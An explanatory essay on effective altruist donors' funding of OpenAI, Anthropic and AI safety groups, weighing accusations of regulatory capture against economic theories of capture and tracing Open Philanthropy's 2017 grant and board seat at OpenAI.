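# Effective altruist funding of AI developers and the charge of regulatory capture

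## Who the donors are and what they are accused of

Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to look for the ways to do the most good. Since 2017, its donors have given money to OpenAI, bought shares in Anthropic and paid for many of the groups that study, test and lobby about AI. In September 2026 the Trump administration attacked the movement by name. Scribner's *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (2026) reports that the Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. It also reports that David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump's former "AI czar", said groups with ties to the movement belonged to a "Doomer Industrial Complex" whose favoured rules could handicap the United States. Critics on the left and people who work on AI safety also object to these donors, and some of their complaints contradict what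 Sacks says.

### Effective altruism and its turn to AI

Effective altruism (EA) goes back to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10% of their income to the charities they judge most effective. Forlini (2026) writes in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* that the idea was to treat charity and ethics like a math problem. A standard example of an effective charity is the Against Malaria Foundation, which hands out insecticide-treated bed nets in sub-Saharan Africa. The nets are cheap, and donors can count the results.

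Effective altruists compare whole causes as well as charities. Coefficient Giving, the movement's dominant grantmaker, scores each cause on importance (how many individuals a problem affects and how deeply), neglectedness (how little philanthropic money it already attracts) and tractability (how far additional money would help). It set out these criteria when it took its present name (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

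Risks from advanced AI scored well on these criteria for anyone who accepted "longtermism", the view that protecting future generations from catastrophe should be a top priority. On this view, even a small chance of human extinction outweighs a great deal of present suffering, because extinction would prevent every later generation from existing. Few donors were funding work on these risks when Coefficient Giving began doing so in 2015. The grantmaker also argues, without relying on longtermism, that competition gives AI companies a reason to spend too little on safety, because they benefit immediately from more capable AI while the risks are uncertain, distant and fall mostly on other people.

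Much of the movement's money has shifted to AI safety, though not everyone in the movement has. Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) uses a public database of EA grants to show that Coefficient Giving granted roughly $840 million in 2025. Nearly $490 million of that went to "long-term and existential risk", overwhelmingly AI safety, and about $150 million went to global health and development. The socialist magazine argues that AI safety now fails the movement's own test, because nobody has a robust technical plan for safe AI and because a field that includes Anthropic, worth around $1.5 trillion at its stock market listing in November 2026, can hardly count as neglected. The objection about tractability is serious, but the one about neglect is weaker because the criterion counts philanthropic money, not what investors spend on building AI.

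### The donors and the two developers

The largest donors are Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, a former journalist. They have given away more than $5 billion through their foundation, Good Ventures, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*. Good Ventures has no staff. Coefficient Giving finds and recommends its grants, and calls itself the foundation's "outsourced foundation staff" (*Who We Are*). Coefficient Giving was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It began as a partnership between Good Ventures and GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell 2017). Other donors now give through it too, supplying over $100 million in 2024 and more than twice that in 2025, but most of the money it distributes still comes from Moskovitz and Tuna.

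Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped create Skype, has funded AI safety groups on a smaller scale and invested in Anthropic. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, came to the movement through MacAskill, whom he met in 2012. He was briefly one of its biggest donors, through the Future Fund, and FTX also bought a stake in Anthropic. FTX collapsed in November 2022, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. Nonprofits that had counted on Future Fund grants lost them or had to pay money back.

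Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a tech culture researcher who has spent years mapping these groups, estimates that such donors have spent more than $1 billion on AI's "existential risk". She identifies Open Philanthropy as "by far" the largest source. Her list, reported in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025), also includes Vitalik Buterin, the creator of the cryptocurrency Ethereum.

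A newer group of donors may soon outspend all of them. Anthropic's seven co-founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, written in March 2026 when investors valued the company at $380 billion, estimated the seven pledges at $37.8 billion. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, they would be worth about four times as much if the founders' percentage stakes have not changed. (Transformer discloses that its own main funder is Coefficient Giving.) Pirate Wires, a publication of the tech right, expects much of the new money at AI companies to pass through a handful of EA-aligned advisers, including Coefficient Giving.

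The two most important recipients are OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI started as a nonprofit in 2015 and later built a large business. Open Philanthropy granted it $30 million in 2017. Anthropic began in 2021, when Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and several colleagues left OpenAI over concerns about how it was developing AI. Anthropic has close personal ties to the movement. Daniela Amodei's husband, Holden Karnofsky, co-founded GiveWell and Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic. Dario Amodei has signed the Giving What We Can pledge, although neither sibling has identified as an effective altruist. In February 2026, nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for an EA conference in San Francisco, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's AI lab combined. Such ties are good evidence of a shared outlook but do little to show who has authority over whom, which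 depends on the form the funding took.

### Grants, shares and gifts to outside groups

A nonprofit has no owners, so a grant to one buys no part of it. The recipient must do what the grant agreement requires, which is usually to spend the money on a stated purpose and report back. A funder that wants more, such as a board seat, has to negotiate for it. Beyond that, the funder's influence comes from the instalments it has yet to pay and the recipient's hope of another grant.

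An investor's shares carry a claim on the company's value and may carry control rights, which are formal powers over decisions, such as a vote, a veto or a board seat. A company that many investors want to fund can sell shares with almost no control rights. Moskovitz, one of Anthropic's earliest investors, was a non-voting observer to its board, according to a New York Times article that Jacobine (2026) excerpted in *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*.

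Shares also tie an investor's wealth to the company's performance, whereas a donor who has paid out a grant can criticise the recipient at no financial cost. A donor who holds Anthropic shares and also funds groups that judge Anthropic therefore has a conflict of interest, whether or not anyone's conduct changes. Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in early 2025 so that they would not profit personally from selling it. The wider financial tie remains, because a nonprofit with Anthropic shares has more to give away when Anthropic does well.

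A donor who gives to an outside group gets no rights over any developer. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports one such gift, Coefficient Giving's $36 million grant to Redwood Research, a nonprofit that investigated a security breach involving OpenAI's AI agents. Any influence the donor gains over OpenAI this way depends on Redwood's findings and on the people who act on them. The donor can have much more influence over the group itself, because an organisation that cannot easily replace a funder has reason to please it. Organisational researchers call this condition resource dependence.

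### Four accusations

The oldest accusation is that donors steered the developers. On the right, the HotAir columnist David Strom makes it in the headline of *Sam Bankman-Fried Is the Spiritual (and Financial) Godfather of Anthropic AI* (2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth derided "defective altruism" after Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its AI without restrictions. From the other side, the philosopher Émile Torres, who once worked among effective altruists and now writes against them, calls Anthropic "basically an EA organization" in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* (2026). Most of the evidence offered concerns early funding and the beliefs of staff. Undue influence here means power over an organisation's decisions beyond what the donor openly holds or the organisation's duties allow. To show it, a critic would need to identify a decision that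 a donor brought about. The Pentagon refusal doesn't show this by itself, because executives who already share a donor's convictions can refuse a contract term without prompting.

A second group of critics argues the reverse, that the developers have made the donors, and everyone the donors pay, dependent on them. In a post on X calling for a congressional investigation, the commentator Kevin Bass claimed that Good Ventures' foundation held Anthropic stock worth $500 million in early 2025 and more than $7.7 billion about 16 months later. Bass (2026) concluded that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, could not judge Anthropic independently and was "on Anthropic's payroll". The figures are Bass's own, and the couple's spokesman has declined to say which nonprofit holds the shares. "Payroll" is also inaccurate, because METR told Transformer that it takes no money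 from AI companies or their executives, and the link Bass describes is indirect, with Anthropic's share price affecting the wealth of a foundation that then funds its grantees. It is still fair to ask whether such indirect dependence affects anyone's judgement, and people inside the field do. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (2026), the grantmaker Austin Chen writes that he suspects Tallinn and Moskovitz are both "pretty leveraged into AI". Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, a group that campaigns for a halt to AI development, has said publicly that Coefficient Giving does not fund her organisation "because they serve Anthropic's interests".

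Other critics say that donors have steered the federal government. *“Effective Altruism” Network Infiltrates Congress, Federal Agencies* (2023), a post on Naked Capitalism, a finance blog hostile to Silicon Valley, took up a Politico investigation of the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit funded by Open Philanthropy. Politico had described Horizon as one piece of a "sprawling web" of influence over AI policy. In November 2025, Sacks extended the claim to public opinion, arguing that "propaganda money" had taught Americans to distrust AI. As proof he cited a poll in which 83% of respondents in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The gap proves little, because the two countries differ in many ways besides the grants of a few foundations. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about EA, made a better objection when he told Fortune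 that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, which are not the dangers the billionaires talk about. An Open Philanthropy spokesperson described its work as "thoughtful nonpartisan" support for managing risks that leaders in both parties recognise.

The accusation that has drawn the most attention is that developers use regulation against their rivals, with the donors' help. Sacks calls this Anthropic's "regulatory capture strategy", meaning that an industry steers regulation to serve itself instead of the public. In a March 2026 podcast quoted by MRC Free Speech America (2026), he said the company wanted a "permissioning regime" in which firms would need Washington's approval to release new models or sell AI chips abroad. The argument is that a large company can afford the lawyers and tests that a licence requires, and a start-up cannot. On this account, the donors help by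 paying for the groups that argue for licensing. Naked Capitalism made much the same argument in 2023 about Silicon Valley incumbents in general. Gizmodo's *Trump AI Czar Is Trying to Take Down Anthropic AI* notes that Sacks is open to a charge of capture himself, since he made much of his fortune by investing in tech companies. More importantly, Sacks conceded on the podcast that Anthropic might be acting from ideology and not from a wish to shut out competitors. If so, the company may still be wrong about regulation, but that is a different charge from regulatory capture.

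People who make one of these accusations often borrow evidence from another, but that evidence does not always support their case. Sacks objects that Moskovitz's money pays people to frighten the public about AI. Elmore objects that the grantmaker distributing that money refuses to fund a group that wants AI stopped. On the left, *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* (Gyauch-Lewis, 2026) treats the movement as a justification that Silicon Valley's rich found for their own power. *What’s the Matter With Effective Altruism?* (Futrelle, 2026), also from the left, dismisses Sacks's theory as a conspiracy tale but argues that the movement's real excesses are far worse.

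### Five questions to ask of each case

Whether a gift or share purchase supports any of these accusations depends first on how large it was relative to the recipient's other money. All of Coefficient Giving's 2025 grants for long-term risks add up to about 0.6% of the more than $80 billion that Anthropic raised in its stock market listing. The same grants are a very large source of money for the safety nonprofits that watch developers, and Coefficient Giving has conceded that it holds "a concentrated share" of philanthropic funding in the field. Timing also matters, since a few million dollars can make far more difference in an organisation's first year than in its tenth.

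A donor's money can come with a voting board seat, an observer seat or a term in a grant agreement. Newspaper accounts call all three "influence", but only the voting seat lets the donor help make decisions.

A donor may never use its rights, so it also matters what conduct changed, such as whether someone reversed a decision, softened a finding or rewrote a rule. Evidence of such changes is usually the scarcest, because dependence tends to work through what people choose not to say, which leaves no record.

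A donor's counterfactual influence is the difference between how a recipient acted and how it would have acted without the donor's money. Donors mostly pick recipients who already agree with them. A grant to such a group doesn't change the group's views, but it may pay for twenty more staff and an office near Congress. With a company, the test is whether other investors would have bought the same shares on the same terms.

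Finally, regulatory capture requires that the industry gain. A donor could use power over a developer or a government to push for rules that cost the whole industry money. That might be objectionable on democratic grounds, but it would not be capture. Moskovitz told The New York Times on the day of the listing that he and Tuna had invested in Anthropic "to promote safety, not racing", and that Anthropic and its rivals should slow down. Investors may well lose money if the companies do so.

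## What regulatory capture means, and whether it can happen without a regulator

Regulatory capture began as an idea about government agencies. American political scientists of the mid-twentieth century wanted to explain why commissions Congress had set up to police railways and other industries so often ended up protecting them. Economists took up the idea in the 1970s and have argued ever since about how capture works and how to prove it. Nearly all of them assumed a regulator, an industry under its authority and a public it was supposed to serve. A foundation that funds a private company doesn't fit this pattern, so "capture" is an awkward term for much of what effective altruist donors have done.

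### From ageing agencies to a market for rules

The political scientist Marver Bernstein gave the best-known early account in *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955). He thought that agencies had a life cycle. Reformers campaign for years before they get a law. The young agency is keen, but its staff are inexperienced and the companies it regulates have better lawyers. Then the public loses interest, the reformers move on, and the agency hears mostly from the companies. In maturity it comes to treat the industry's health as its own responsibility, and in old age it defends existing arrangements. This can happen without bribery, because the companies stay involved after the public and the reformers have stopped following the agency's work.

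George Stigler, a Chicago economist, made a harsher argument in "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971). Carrigan and Coglianese explain in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that he treated regulation as a product that industries buy from politicians. Only the state can lawfully compel people to pay or obey, and a business can profit from that power in four ways: subsidies, limits on entry to its market, rules that hold back substitutes for its product, or fixed prices. Subsidies are less attractive than they look because new firms arrive to share them, whereas a barrier to entry keeps new firms out. In return for these favours, companies offer campaign contributions, fund-raising, jobs for party members and help getting out the vote.

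Voters let this happen because each of them has little at stake. Suppose a rule costs 100 million customers one dollar a year each and five companies share the proceeds. No customer will spend an evening studying the rule to save a dollar. Each company gains $20 million, so it can spend several million on lobbying and still profit. Economists call this pattern concentrated benefits and diffuse costs. Dickinson (2026), a law professor, applies it to technology in *Law Proofing the Future* and expects companies like Google and Facebook to shape the rules meant to constrain them. Dickinson would therefore leave AI mostly to the existing law of fraud, contract and injury.

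The same reasoning can also support a donor who pays for lobbying. Scattered voters have no reason to fund campaigns on their own behalf, so a philanthropist who funds one may be supplying the advocacy Stigler thought they lacked. That defence works only if the donor wants roughly what the voters would want.

Stigler's evidence was thin. One of his tests compared truck size and weight limits across the American states in the 1930s. The limits were stricter where railway hauls were short, and because trucks competed most with railways over short distances, Stigler inferred that the railways had obtained the limits they wanted. Carrigan and Coglianese report an alternative explanation from the political scientist Daniel Carpenter. Thinly populated states have longer railway hauls, and heavy trucks also endanger fewer people there, so a regulator who cared only about safety might have set the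 same limits. Later events also fit the theory poorly. Within a decade the United States had deregulated airlines and trucking, and it had passed environmental and consumer laws that industry opposed. Sam Peltzman revised the theory in 1976 so that a regulator seeks support from several groups and gives no single industry everything it wants.

### A worked example of a fixed cost

A rule can be a barrier to entry even if it treats every company alike. For example, a market might have one large firm and ten small ones, and a new rule might require each of them to spend $5 million a year on tests and paperwork.

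| | The large firm | Each small firm |
|---|---|---|
| Annual sales | $2,000 million | $40 million |
| Profit before the rule (10% of sales) | $200 million | $4 million |
| Cost of the rule | $5 million | $5 million |
| Cost as a share of sales | 0.25% | 12.5% |
| Profit after the rule | $195 million | loss of $1 million |

The small firms close, and the customers who spent $400 million a year with them have to buy elsewhere. If a quarter of that spending moves to the large firm, its sales rise by $100 million and, at the same margin, its profit rises by $10 million to $205 million, more than it earned before the rule. The large firm needs only one-eighth of the small firms' sales to match its earlier profit.

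Lawmakers can reverse the result with an exemption. If the rule applies only to firms with sales above $500 million, the small firms carry on as before and the large one pays $5 million without gaining an advantage over them. A big company's support for a safety law is therefore much better evidence of a plan to shut out rivals if the law also covers those rivals.

Rules often burden small firms more than large ones. *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (Conversable Economist, 2022) gives two of Peltzman's examples. Established firms can more easily afford the proof of safety and effectiveness that the Food and Drug Administration requires for new drugs than small innovators can, and the Dodd-Frank banking reforms of 2010 led many smaller banks to leave the market. Both sets of rules may still be worth their cost. A fixed cost hurts small firms whether the rule's supporters wanted safer medicines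 or fewer competitors, so the harm to small firms isn't evidence of which they wanted.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked at the Federal Trade Commission, described in 1983 how people with quite different motives can support the same rule. His example was the ban on Sunday liquor sales in parts of the American South. Baptists supported it because they thought drinking on a Sunday was wrong. Bootleggers supported it because their legal competitors had to close for the day. The Baptists gave politicians a reason they could repeat in public and the bootleggers provided the money, without the two groups having to meet.

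The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, applies the bootleggers-and-Baptists theory to AI and casts "AI safety advocates" as the Baptists. The bootleggers would be large developers that expect a safety law to hurt their rivals more than themselves, and donors such as Moskovitz and Tuna would be paying for the Baptists' campaign. This is more careful than David Sacks's accusation because it doesn't require anyone to be lying.

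Yandle's version of the charge is also harder to answer. Donors often reply to talk of capture by saying that they sincerely fear a catastrophe, but in Yandle's theory the Baptists are sincere. Large developers lobbying against a bill would count against the theory, because the Baptists would then have no bootleggers on their side. The details of the bill matter as well. Sincere campaigners should be willing to drop any clause that burdens small firms without making anyone safer, while a company that wants protection should fight to keep it. A bill with both kinds of supporter may still be a good one.

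### Capture through information and through company

An agency is worth capturing only if it can do something for the industry. In 1991 the French economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole modeled an agency that can help a company by withholding information. In their model, a legislature buys a service from the company without knowing what the service costs to provide, and employs the agency to find out. Say the legislature is paying $100 million and the true cost is $80 million. If the agency reports this, the company loses $20 million, so the company would pay the agency up to $20 million to report finding nothing. The legislature can outbid the company by rewarding the agency for what it uncovers. It can also rewrite the contract to reduce the hidden profit at stake.

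The legal scholar Wendy Wagner described nearly the opposite technique, in which companies send an agency so much technical material that its staff, and any public-interest group trying to follow the case, can't keep up. She called this information capture. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for signs of it in 2,664 public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. They used a language model to identify every source cited in the comments, then compared the types of commenter. Among comments of equal length, those from businesses contained less evidence, while those from universities, civil society groups and government bodies cited more research and more law. Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little support for the idea that public comments alone are a route to information capture. However, their comparison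 controls for length, and Wagner's idea is mainly about volume. Public comments also don't show what companies tell officials in private meetings.

James Kwak, another legal scholar, studied how finance was regulated before the 2008 crash and described "cultural capture", which can happen without any payment. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) summarizes his argument that officials are more willing to adopt a view when it comes from people they see as members of their own group, people in their social circle or people of higher status.

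Of these mechanisms, Kwak's comes closest to what critics say about effective altruism, whose members work for the donors, research groups and developers and often know one another. It is also the hardest to demonstrate, because an official may agree with an effective altruist simply because both have read the same research. Better evidence than agreement would be an official who changed position after joining effective altruists' social circle, or who accepted an argument from a friend after dismissing it from a stranger. A critic would also have to show that the industry benefited.

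### The standard of proof

When the economist Ernesto Dal Bó reviewed the research in 2006, "regulatory capture" had two meanings. In the narrow one, regulated monopolies manipulate the agencies that are supposed to control them. In the broad one, special interests of any kind affect what the state does in any field. A foundation that pays for lobbying in Congress clearly fits the broad meaning, but so does a trade union or church that lobbies. *Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026), a paper on the risks of relying too much on AI, uses a definition between these two, which covers "other special interest groups" as well as the industry, but only where regulators serve those groups instead of the general public.

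The definition most often quoted today comes from Carpenter and Moss, who edited *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013). They define capture as regulation that is "consistently or repeatedly" moved away from the public interest and towards the interests of the regulated industry by "the intent and action of the industry ...". According to New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, Carpenter and Moss wanted a definition this precise because most people who allege capture make no rigorous attempt to show causation.

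Carpenter's own chapter in the book turns the definition into a test. An accuser must first say what the public interest required, specifically enough that evidence could prove the accuser wrong. The accuser must then show that policy moved away from that and towards what the industry wanted. Finally, the accuser needs evidence that the industry pushed for the change and that this pressure plausibly caused a good part of it. Showing that a rule suits a company, or that it is a bad rule, isn't enough; as ProMarket puts it, an inefficient set of regulations "does not equate to capture".

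Capture also comes in degrees. Moss and Carpenter write in their conclusion that the latest research shows it to be "neither absolute nor uni-dimensional". They call it weak when the public is still better off with the regulation than without it, and strong when the public would be better off with none. Carpenter adds the idea of corrosive capture, in which an industry uses its influence to weaken regulation. A company can capture policy by getting a rule delayed, diluted or left unenforced, whereas Stigler had mostly pictured companies asking for more rules.

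If a donor-funded group drafted an AI licensing bill and Congress passed it over the opposition of the largest developers, the law would not count as capture under this test, because the industry did not bring it about. If the same developers had quietly helped write the bill so that most of the cost fell on smaller rivals and the public gained no safety in return, it would be capture in the strict sense. The donors would then have helped pay for it, possibly without knowing.

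### What researchers have found in AI policy

Kevin Wei and colleagues carried out the most direct study of capture in American AI policy. Wei, then a fellow at the RAND think tank, held 17 interviews in January and February 2024, one with a group. The interviewees included a current and a former congressional staffer, academics, think-tank staff, foundation grantmakers and four European policy experts. None worked for a company that builds general-purpose AI. Wei showed each interviewee a list of ways companies can influence policy and asked which mattered most at the time.

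Agenda-setting, meaning that companies decide which problems officials talk about and which solutions look normal, came up in 15 of the 17 interviews. Advocacy such as lobbying and private meetings came up in 13, influence over academics in 10, and companies' control of information in nine. Influence through status and influence over the media each came up in seven. Nobody thought that regulators identified with the AI industry in the way Kwak had described in finance, though interviewees did speak of politicians who wanted to be close to "the cool tech CEO".

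Most of them feared that companies would use this influence to get weak rules or none at all. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, which is the danger Sacks and many others have in mind. One of the three, an economist, said that talk of regulatory barriers "just simply doesn't apply when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs". A $5 million compliance bill would add half a percent to the cost of a $1 billion training run. The argument is weaker for small companies that adapt existing models cheaply, if a rule covers them too. A former congressional staffer suggested that a large company may also want the law to require what it already does, so that it spends nothing extra while its competitors have to catch up.

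Wei and colleagues are cautious about regulatory capture. Most of their interviewees did not believe it had already happened, and they gave 14 different answers when asked what AI regulation was for, which makes it hard to say when policy has departed from the public interest. The number of interviewees who mentioned a channel of influence doesn't measure its effect. The study covers corporate influence but not donor influence. Wei and colleagues also warn that accusations of capture can be self-serving, and name Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, among those whose use of the term in 2023 seemed to suit their own interests. They cite research on Boston, where talk of captured regulators helped to legitimise the deregulation of taxis and ride-hailing.

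Other researchers share the older fear of too much regulation. Metcalf (2025), in *AI safety and regulatory capture*, argues that AI safety has "enormous potential" for capture because the subject is technical, the stakes are high and a few large firms hold most of the power. Rules that the public supports for good reasons could then entrench those firms and shut out smaller developers. Metcalf defines capture as organisations with economic or political power using regulation "to unjustly enrich themselves". A foundation, which sells nothing, could meet this definition, but only if the regulation made it richer.

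Metcalf and Wei's interviewees describe two dangers that could occur together. A large developer might support a licence that smaller firms cannot afford and still resist any inspection of its most advanced models.

Companies can also prevent a law by offering a substitute. Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, explain how safety tests can serve this purpose. A developer publishes a policy promising extra precautions if tests show that a model has become dangerous, and presents the tests as good science. When legislators propose to make such precautions compulsory, the developer replies that the science is too immature. In 2024 Dario Amodei, responding to a California safety bill, called the "nascency" of this science "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". OpenAI had made a similar point in 2023. As further research makes the tests more respectable, the voluntary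 policy starts to look sufficient.

Both researchers making this criticism have posts at a Berkeley centre that works on making AI safe, so they are not hostile to the field. They do not argue that the tests are useless or that the companies are insincere. The companies' two positions are compatible, because a test can be good enough to justify a firm's caution and still too crude for deciding who has broken the law. Yew and Judge come closest to showing an effect on legislation with the European Union's AI Act, which exempts much open-source software. Google had asked for such an exemption in 2021, but others had wanted it too, so on Carpenter's test this is a reason to investigate further and does not yet prove capture.

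*Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, from the AI Accountability Lab, has the largest count of alleged cases. The lab drew up 27 patterns of "corporate capture", looked for them in 100 articles published around the negotiations over the AI Act and three international AI summits, and found 249 matches. These show how often reporters describe such conduct, but each match needs further investigation, because an article about a lobbying meeting rarely establishes what the meeting changed.

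### Donors, developers and the missing regulator

If a foundation gives money to an AI company and receives a seat on its board, this can't be regulatory capture under the Carpenter and Moss definition. Both are private, so there is no regulator, and neither has been given authority over an industry, so there is no public mandate to divert. If the foundation persuades the company to change course, it has influenced a business as investors and donors often do.

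The influence also runs in the opposite direction from capture, in which the supervised party gains power over its supervisor. A donor who pushes a developer to test its models more carefully is trying to supervise it. That may be presumptuous, and the donor may be mistaken about what is safe, but it looks more like unofficial regulation than regulatory capture.

There is still a good case for using the word "capture" where no government agency is involved, because some private organisations owe a duty to the public. A nonprofit receives tax advantages in return for pursuing a stated purpose, and state officials can take it to court if it abandons that purpose. OpenAI, for example, promised to develop AI for the benefit of humanity. When such an organisation builds a large business, its board is supposed to make sure the business serves that purpose. If the executives win over the board instead,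 they gain control of the people meant to supervise them, and the public loses much as it does when an industry wins over an agency.

The case is stronger still for private evaluators. Wei and colleagues include "private regulator capture" among their mechanisms, meaning company influence over auditors and standards bodies that do a regulator's work. METR does some of this work when it tests AI models. Laffont and Tirole's reasoning applies to an evaluator with hardly any change, because an evaluator may discover something that a developer would pay to keep quiet. Yew and Judge draw a comparison with credit-rating agencies, which had an incentive to give bonds good ratings because the banks that issued them paid the agencies' fees. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that governments authorise private bodies to certify AI developers,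 which would get protection from some lawsuits in return. The certifiers would then have a public mandate, so their capture could be called regulatory capture even under a strict definition.

It makes sense to speak of capture without a government when a body has a duty to oversee someone and the party it oversees turns it away from that duty. Some writers use the word more broadly. Chalkidis and Søgaard write of "academic research capture" when universities follow the industry's research agenda, and Ericson, Carli and colleagues (2025), in *AI Policy for Whom?*, want to free AI policy from "capitalist capture". When the word is used this broadly, readers can no longer tell who had a duty or which decision changed.

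Most accusations against effective altruist donors don't meet this condition. A donor who influences a developer or funds an evaluator isn't the party under supervision, and one who funds an evaluator has no obvious reason to want lenient tests. That changes if the donor also owns shares in the developer being tested, but the evaluator would still have to soften its work for this to count as capture.

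### More exact names for the same worries

Four other terms cover most of what critics mean when they speak of capture by donors. Each calls for different evidence.

| Term | What a critic has to show | What is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Resource dependence | A funder supplies money that the organisation needs, can withhold it and would be hard to replace | A large grant to an organisation with other willing funders |
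| Conflict of interest | The same person or body has a duty to judge fairly and a stake in the result | A stake that ended before the duty began |
| Mission drift | An organisation stated a purpose and then made a series of decisions that departed from it | One disputed decision |
| Donor control | The donor has a vote, a veto or a contract term that decides the matter, or demonstrably dictated a decision | A decision that the donor happens to like |

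The classic account of resource dependence is *The External Control of Organizations* (1978), by Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik. Two nonprofits might each get $6 million of a $10 million budget from the same foundation. If two other foundations have offered to replace that money for one of them, only the other nonprofit has much reason to worry about offending its funder. A foundation with a lot to spend and few capable groups to fund also depends on its grantees. Pfeffer and Salancik noticed that organisations often offer board seats to the people they depend on, to keep their support, so a donor's seat on a board may have been the recipient's idea.

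A group can depend on a funder without having changed its behaviour, because funders often choose groups that already agree with them. A researcher could test whether the money made a difference by comparing what a group published before and after its first grant, or by comparing its publications with those of similar groups that never took the money. Neither method is perfect, since people also change their minds for good reasons.

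A conflict of interest is much easier to establish, because a critic may need only share registers, employment records and grant lists. The usual remedies are to disclose the interest, step aside from the decision or sell the stake. Critics tend to overreach by treating a real conflict as proof of biased judgement.

Mission drift can happen without anyone intending it. A nonprofit developer that needs billions of dollars for computing power may become more commercial with each round of fundraising, even if none of its early donors wanted that. The donors' failing would then be having too little influence.

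Donor control is the most serious of the four charges, and proving it requires the strongest records, such as minutes, votes, contracts or messages that show a donor giving an instruction and the organisation obeying it. Even then, the control may be legitimate. An organisation that knowingly gives a donor a board seat has agreed to let the donor's director vote. The influence becomes undue if the director puts the donor's wishes ahead of a director's duty to the organisation.

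## 2015 to 2021: the $30 million grant to OpenAI and the board seat that came with it

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI, and Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, joined OpenAI's board. OpenAI was then a nonprofit with about 40 staff. People who think effective altruists bought control of an AI developer often cite this grant, and so do people in AI safety who think OpenAI gained more from the deal than Open Philanthropy did. Karnofsky had a vote, but he was one of several directors, and within about two years OpenAI was raising much larger sums.

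### OpenAI's first donors

Sam Altman, then president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, suggested the project to Elon Musk in May 2015. A month later he proposed that five people govern it: Musk, Altman himself, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz. Their messages, collected in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, show that Altman wanted Moskovitz's help in governing OpenAI almost two years before any of Moskovitz's money arrived. The five-person group never formed, and when OpenAI launched in December 2015, Musk and Altman were its only directors.

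OpenAI announced at its launch that its backers had committed $1 billion. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman had planned to raise $100 million, but Musk thought that would sound hopeless beside what Google and Facebook were spending. He promised to cover whatever other donors did not. But the tax returns collected in ProPublica's *Openai Inc* show contributions of only $13.8 million in 2016 and about $133 million over the six years to 2021, or 13% of the announced sum.

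In September 2016 Microsoft offered to sell OpenAI $60 million worth of computing for $10 million, on draft terms that required OpenAI to "evangelize" Microsoft's products to other researchers. Musk wrote that the offer made him feel nauseous, and Microsoft dropped the requirement. Six months later, Open Philanthropy asked for a board seat with its $30 million grant.

### What Open Philanthropy gave and what it got

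OpenAI began the talks by asking for money for safety research. Open Philanthropy proposed a broader arrangement and published the terms in *OpenAI — General Support* (2017). It would pay $10 million a year for three years, which OpenAI could spend as it liked. Karnofsky would join the board and, with one other director, oversee OpenAI's work on safety and governance. Open Philanthropy would own no shares.

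OpenAI worked mostly on making AI more capable at the time, and Open Philanthropy's money could now pay for that as well as for safety research. In exchange for giving up the restriction, Open Philanthropy got a say in how the whole organisation was run. The restriction may not have been much to give up, because a restricted grant would have freed some of OpenAI's other money for capabilities research anyway.

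Open Philanthropy wrote that "the case for this grant hinges on the benefits we anticipate from our partnership". It wanted to be close to organisations outside universities and government that employed top AI researchers, were advancing the field and were trying to build transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. It thought OpenAI and Google's DeepMind fitted this description best. It reasoned that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably affect the outcome far more than any group that worked only on reducing risk.

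Karnofsky expected to visit OpenAI about once a week. He planned to argue for good basic research, careful study of future policy problems, and alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend. He also hoped to connect OpenAI with groups worried about AI risk, such as the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, another Open Philanthropy grantee. OpenAI did not promise to take his advice, and the published terms gave him no veto.

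Open Philanthropy also explained in a 2017 footnote why it usually avoided paying too large a share of anyone's budget. A grantee might come to depend on it and answer mainly to it. Open Philanthropy would then have to choose between risking bad advice that no other funder could balance and leaving the grantee accountable to almost nobody. It was comfortable with its share of OpenAI's funding, but admitted that this was "less true" of the other groups it had funded in the field. Critics raised the same problem, known as resource dependence, about safety nonprofits years later.

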